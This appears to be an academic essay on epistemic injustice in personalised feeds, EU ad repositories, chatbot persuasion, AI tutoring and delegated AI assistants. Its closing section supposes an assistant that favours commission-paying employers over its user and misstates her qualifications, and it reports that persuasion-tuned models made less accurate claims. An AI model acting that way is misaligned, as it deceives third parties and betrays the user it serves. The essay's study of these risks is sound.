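For their claim about job advertisements, Milano and Prunkl cite *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015) by Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated users, half set to "female" in Google's advertising settings and half to "male". All of them visited the same employment websites and then a news site, where the researchers recorded the advertisements they received. Advertisements for a career coaching service that promoted executive jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the male group and 318 times for the female group.

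The simulated users differed only in the sex the researchers had randomly assigned them, so this is good evidence that the setting affected which advertisements appeared. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the coaching company or competing advertisers were responsible. The study is more than a decade old, and it does not show that women saw only low-paid jobs.

Later work showed that a gap in who sees an ad can arise even when the advertiser does not ask for one. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook with the same target audience and budget. Facebook showed the ads for lumber industry jobs to an audience that was about 90% male, and the ads for supermarket cashier jobs to one that was about 85% female. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex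 in how Facebook showed job advertisements to Dutch users. The case grew out of tests by the campaign group Global Witness.

In all three cases, outsiders found the difference by examining many advertisements or their audiences. This supports the claim that a single user can discover very little. It also suggests that Milano and colleagues are too pessimistic about proactive monitoring, since nobody had to wait for a job-seeker to complain. But the investigators already had a reason to compare men with women. Monitoring could more easily miss differences between groups that nobody yet has an obvious reason to compare, such as people who browse late at night on old phones and everyone else.

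### When isolation affects everyone

Personalisation prevents people from seeing one another's feeds. Milano and Prunkl argue that this isolation is an injustice even though it affects everyone, because it hides evidence of discrimination and so does the most damage to groups that already suffer it.

That is plausible, but Fricker's account also depends on how the gap in shared concepts arose. On Clanchy's reading, Fricker requires the gap to result from the "hermeneutical marginalisation" of a group to which the victim belongs. A group is marginalised in this way when others exclude or subordinate its members in activities that create and spread concepts, such as journalism, law and politics. Clanchy argues that the victim need not belong to the group. A man sexually harassed by his boss in the early 1970s would have lacked the same concept that Wood lacked, probably for much the same reason,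 and would also have suffered an injustice. Clanchy still requires some group's marginalisation to have caused the gap, because otherwise the person has suffered only a harm and not an injustice.

Clanchy's version suits profiling better than Fricker's. A man whose browsing resembles that of women returning to work might see the same poor vacancies and could be a victim too. But the bank manager does not become a victim just because his feed is private. If a concept is missing only because the technology is new, its absence is not due to any group's exclusion.

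Milano and Prunkl therefore need to show both that marginalised groups suffer more from the gaps and that exclusion helps cause them. They offer some support for the second claim, arguing that groups poorly represented in training data cannot contribute equally to what a system learns, and that the communities most affected by moderation have no say in its categories. But nearly all users have no say in those categories, so the case for injustice has to rest on particular groups and particular missing concepts.

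### Online communities and opaque systems

The internet also gives people new ways to compare experiences. Milano and Prunkl grant that it has never been easier for members of marginalised groups who are online to find one another. Before the UK's 2019 election, some broadcasters asked their audiences to send in political advertisements from their feeds, which helped campaigners and academics analyse them. Milano and Prunkl also grant that isolation can be welcome when anonymity lets people explore ideas safely.

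But in that case somebody organised the comparison, and people already had reason to be suspicious of political advertising. Wood also knew that something was wrong before she spoke to Farley's group. A woman who sees a page of dull job advertisements has no such reason to compare it with what others see. Online communities show that people can still compare experiences despite fragmentation, but these communities help her only once somebody raises the subject.

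Milano and Prunkl distinguish fragmentation from opacity, which they also consider important. A system is opaque when people cannot see how it reaches its results. In *Epistemic injustice and data science technologies*, Symons and Alvarado (2022) argue that such technologies can wrong people as knowers even when they do no other harm. Milano and Prunkl read them as linking this wrong to opacity.

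Users can understand how a platform profiles them without being able to compare their experiences, and vice versa. If a platform fully explained the job-seeker's profile to her, she still could not compare it with anyone else's. If it kept its algorithm secret but let users see one another's feeds, women might well notice that men were being shown better jobs. Datta's team found a disparity without seeing Google's code, but they could not tell who had caused it. Comparison can reveal unequal treatment, but assigning responsibility usually requires some knowledge of how the system works.

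Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, offers a rival diagnosis that does not depend on isolation, in which machine-learning systems tend to treat information as relevant only if it is statistically dominant and so serve minorities badly. In one example, a girl searches Google to understand her feelings for other girls and finds mostly heterosexual perspectives and sexualised content. She would have the same difficulty if everyone saw identical results. More personalisation might help her, although it could make fragmentation worse.

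### What Europe's advertisement repositories have delivered

In 2021 Milano and colleagues described the civic model as consistent with the EU's proposed Digital Services Act, which would require platforms to publish searchable repositories of advertisements. The Act now applies, and according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, this requirement covers platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU population visit each month. They must disclose what each advertisement contained, who paid for it, which groups the advertiser targeted and how many people it reached. The information must stay available until a year after the advertisement last appeared.

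On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching this duty and two others. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that this was the first fine on a very large platform under the Act. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) sets out preliminary findings, which X disputed. To search X's repository, users had to enter an advertiser's account, one member state and a period, and they could not search by content, payer or target group. Every report, even an empty one, took at least three minutes and twenty seconds because the tool waited for the browser to check on it 100 times. Researchers also searched the repository for a random sample of 250 advertisements that X had shown to users in France and found only 58% of them.

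A representative of CheckFirst, a research company, told the Commission that people could search the repository only for advertisements they had already identified. A job-seeker could not use it to find vacancies she was never shown, because she would not know which employers to search for. Other repositories have been more useful. The decision mentions a study by AI Forensics that detected disinformation campaigns, probably of Russian origin, on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European elections. The Commission concluded that X's limited search tool would have made such campaigns impossible to detect on X. TikTok has since made binding commitments to show advertisements in full and update its repository faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

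X has promised better search, faster responses and more information. The European Commission has given the company six months to deliver, according to its July announcement, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), although the EU's Board for Digital Services had judged the overall plan insufficient. X's parent company has asked a court to annul the decision (EUR-Lex, 2026). In September the United States sought to intervene on X's side, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine after U.S. seeks to join* (2026).

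Even a repository that met every requirement would leave out part of what the job-seeker needs. Under the Act's preamble, repositories should include information about how platforms deliver advertisements, but the list of required data does not include a breakdown of recipients by sex. Ali and colleagues gave Facebook the same target audience for every job, so the required entries for two advertisements could look alike even though one reached mostly men and the other mostly women. With a good search tool, the job-seeker could learn that better-paid vacancies exist, but she might still not learn that the platform had shown them mainly to men.

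## Language models and AI assistants: borrowed knowledge and delegated choice

Milano has written much less about language models than about recommenders and profiling. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two brief journal comments and a few technical surveys with computer scientists, and she has given some talks. She has also kept working on recommenders. The Technical University of Munich lists a July 2025 talk in Glasgow on recommender systems and epistemic polarisation, a title she had already used at the London School of Economics in March 2024. An account of language models in Milano's terms therefore has to rely on other people's arguments and evidence for much of its content.

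### When the system writes what it recommends

A conventional recommender ranks items that somebody else made. The survey of generative recommenders that Milano wrote with Deldjoo and colleagues describes how language models change recommendation. Users can say what they want in ordinary language, such as "something like my last book, but less grim". The model receives this as a prompt, often with titles the user recently liked and an instruction to name the next few. In some systems, a search program first picks the candidates and the language model then reorders them. A conversational system can also ask questions and respond to criticism of its suggestions, so the dialogue becomes a new source of data about the user.

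Such systems can also explain their suggestions, but users should be cautious about these explanations. According to the survey, developers often train them on customer reviews, because reviewers tend to say why they chose an item. A reviewer's reason for liking a hotel may not be the system's reason for recommending it. The system may cite the hotel's quiet rooms when it ranked the hotel highly because similar guests had clicked on it. The user then has a reason to choose the hotel but still doesn't know why the system recommended it.

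The survey's discussion of harms is mostly a list of familiar concerns about older recommenders, along with added risks such as social bias that the model brings from outside the recommendation data. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024), a book-length follow-up that Milano also co-wrote, goes further and gives three reasons why generative systems could influence people more strongly. They can write new content for one person's interests and weaknesses, use detailed data to shift what they offer so gradually that the user hardly notices, and hold a conversation, which builds trust.

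The book also distinguishes between nudges, manipulation and exploitation, which Milano's 2020 review did not. A nudge can be resisted and fits the user's underlying preferences, manipulation is harder to resist, and exploitation goes against those preferences. This definition of manipulation is too broad, because a sound argument can also be very hard to resist.

Generated content could worsen epistemic fragmentation, since a message written for one user may never reach anyone else. But Deldjoo and colleagues also see possible benefits. A user can read and correct a profile written in plain language, for example by telling the system to leave out her age. Tailored messages might also help people in hostile groups find common ground.

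### What a large persuasion experiment found

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how far chatbots can change political opinions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Their three experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings of people a chatbot had tried to persuade with those of control groups.

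The chatbots changed opinions. Further training in persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made a difference of up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring the message to the participant added less than one point on average, which counts against the book's emphasis on personalisation, at least for political argument.

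The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

This is strong evidence of influence, but whether it is evidence of manipulation depends on how the influence worked. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Gaslighting, which undermines someone's sense of reality, harms their autonomy whatever they decide. Tailoring a rational argument to someone's interests doesn't harm their autonomy, although the decision may still turn out badly for them. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with relevant, true facts has persuaded her in the ordinary way.

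The loss of accuracy makes the result more worrying, because a voter who hears twenty claims in ten minutes cannot check them all, and some may be false. On Klenk's account of manipulation as indifference, a company that trains a model only to change opinions, without caring whether its claims are true, is close to a clear case of manipulation. On the account of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, the influence would also have to be hidden and exploit a weakness, which the experiment was not designed to establish. The experiment therefore supports a worry about manipulation only on some accounts, and mainly for models tuned to persuade. The more recent *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, but this does not show that AI is manipulative.

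### An answer and the ability to judge it

Most people who consult a chatbot want an answer, and there may be nobody trying to change their mind. Milano's comment with McGrane and Leonelli concerns universities, where this use is very common. Its main claim, taken from the title, is that language models "challenge the future of higher education". Milano returned to the subject in a June 2026 keynote in Lugano, which the programme of SUPSI's *Symposium on GenAI in Higher Education* (2026) lists as "Borrowed Wisdom: AI-assisted learning and the temptation of easy knowledge".

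Suppose two students read about a drug trial in which most patients recovered, and have to say whether the drug works. One asks a chatbot, which replies that the trial shows little because it had no control group. The other works this out herself, because she knows that many patients would have recovered anyway. Both now have the right answer, but the first has borrowed hers. Their teacher gives them another trial, which has a control group but lost half its patients before the end. The student who worked out her own answer can at least start looking for the flaw, but the other has to ask the chatbot again, and can't tell it is wrong if it calls the trial sound.

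Plato discusses a similar case in the *Meno*. A guide with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa gets travellers there just as well as one who knows the way. But the first guide has no account of why the opinion is right, and without one the opinion is easily lost.

Borrowing knowledge can be sensible, since nobody can check everything. A patient who trusts a competent doctor is being sensible, but she needs some reason to think the doctor is competent. This need is related to a technical meaning of "easy knowledge" that Milano, a formal epistemologist, may have had in mind. In a 2002 paper, Stewart Cohen asked what follows if people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable. Suppose the first student asks a chatbot twenty questions and believes every answer. She counts all twenty as correct and concludes that the chatbot is very reliable. Her conclusion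 is unjustified because she never compared the answers with anything else. To test the chatbot, she needs another source or some skill of her own.

In Milano and Prunkl's terms, the chatbot supports her capacity for enquiry if the remark about control groups prompts her to find out why they matter, and weakens it if she gets used to stopping at the answer.

Lindebaum and colleagues extend the worry from individual students to academics and universities. They count all three as epistemic agents because they create, transmit and use knowledge, and argue that language models are turning them into "epistemic consumers" of what companies provide. They distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A company whose system delivers a course can affect both by selecting the facts students meet and the methods they use to work on problems. They fear the eventual result will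 be "organized immaturity", in which people who depend on such systems lose the capacity to reason in public.

The distinction between the two kinds of knowledge is useful, and *Bullshit Universities* similarly argues that students have to learn *how* in order to learn *that*, and that they learn partly from teachers as role models. The larger claim about public reason has less support. Lindebaum and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which greater confidence in AI was associated with less critical thinking, and greater confidence in one's own ability with more. This is a correlation, and people who already think less critically may trust AI more. Textbooks and examination boards have also long chosen facts and methods for students. AI differs in that a few companies could make these choices for very many universities at once, with little academic scrutiny.

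### Learning with and without a chatbot

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial, published in 2025, that tests part of this worry. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 839 high school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics in three groups. One could use GPT-4 freely, another used GPT-4 instructed to tutor them and withhold direct answers, and a control group had no AI. All the pupils then sat an examination without help.

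During practice, pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that they did 17% worse in the exam. That difference is 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of the control group to roughly its 42nd percentile. Pupils with the tutoring version scored almost the same as the control group, only 0.01 standard deviations lower. The restrictions therefore prevented most of the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that this is no evidence that the tutor improved what pupils could do alone.

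Bastani's team also asked pupils how they thought they had done. Those with unrestricted access did not realise they had learned less. This finding matters most for epistemic agency, because pupils who overestimate their understanding have no reason to go back and study.

Other trials have found benefits. In a study by Kestin and colleagues, undergraduate physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes, at least immediately afterwards. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found that in British classrooms, Google's LearnLM, supervised by human tutors, helped pupils correct misconceptions as well as human tutors alone did. The trial could not show whether the gains last. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain on a larger scale.

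In all three, the AI was designed for teaching. Many students instead use a general chatbot at home, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that AI can easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work, and concludes that AI reduced both how long pupils studied and how much they learned. Pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's, but it comes from ordinary use.

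These studies support the claim that students often learn less when a chatbot does the exercise for them, but they make it hard to argue that chatbots damage learning in general. Milano's concern is broader than what the studies measure. A pupil who can solve an equation without help may still be unable to tell when a confidently worded answer about history or medicine is wrong.

### Letting an assistant choose

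A student who gets an answer from a language model still has to decide what to do with it, but an AI assistant can take over that decision too. Milano and Nyholm claim in the title of their 2024 comment that advanced assistants acting on our behalf "may not be ethically or legally feasible". Companies now sell consumers assistants that send email and make purchases through users' connected accounts. This shows that such assistants are technically feasible, at least for everyday tasks, and that the law has not kept them off the market. It doesn't show that they treat their users well, or who has to pay when they make a costly mistake.

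If the job-seeker from the earlier examples gives an assistant her CV and tells it to apply for anything suitable, this doesn't necessarily reduce her autonomy. People often delegate to travel agents and solicitors, and she may prefer to spend her time on something other than application forms. She can also tell the assistant what she cares about, which a feed may never infer from her clicks.

Google DeepMind's report *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes assistants as systems that plan and carry out actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. It treats alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them over another. If the job-seeker's assistant prioritises employers who pay its developer a commission, it favours the developer over her. If it sends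 400 careless applications in a night, it may help her slightly while making recruitment worse for everyone else, even if it follows her instructions exactly.

Philosophers have developed a test for such cases called "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person who designed or used the system understood what it could do and can properly answer for the outcome.

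The job-seeker's assistant could fail either condition. Perhaps she would accept lower pay to live near her mother but never thought to say so, and the assistant turns down the only local job. Her reasons then have no effect on a decision made in her name. Or perhaps the assistant tells an employer that she has a forklift licence when she doesn't. She didn't write or see the sentence, and no engineer at the company that built the assistant foresaw it. Somebody may still be legally liable, but it is harder to find a person who understood enough to deserve the blame.

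The law answers some of these questions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, so an assistant's purchase can bind its user. A human agent, however, usually owes the client loyalty and can be sued for breaking that duty. Software cannot owe a duty, so either a company owes it or no one does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. That case was fairly simple because the airline ran the chatbot, which provided information on its behalf. The job-seeker's assistant acts for her, but another company built it and decides how it works.

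One safeguard is to make the assistant ask before it acts. If it asks about every application, the job-seeker keeps control but saves little time, and after the thirtieth request she may approve without reading. An assistant that asks only about important decisions has to judge what is important to her, and it misjudged that with the local job. A sensible compromise is to require her approval for actions that are expensive or hard to undo and let her reverse the rest.

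Even then, she can approve only the vacancies the assistant shows her, whereas with a feed she could at least scroll further. To judge the assistant's work, she would also need a record of which jobs it rejected and why, and she would need to understand the job market well enough to notice when its reasons are bad.
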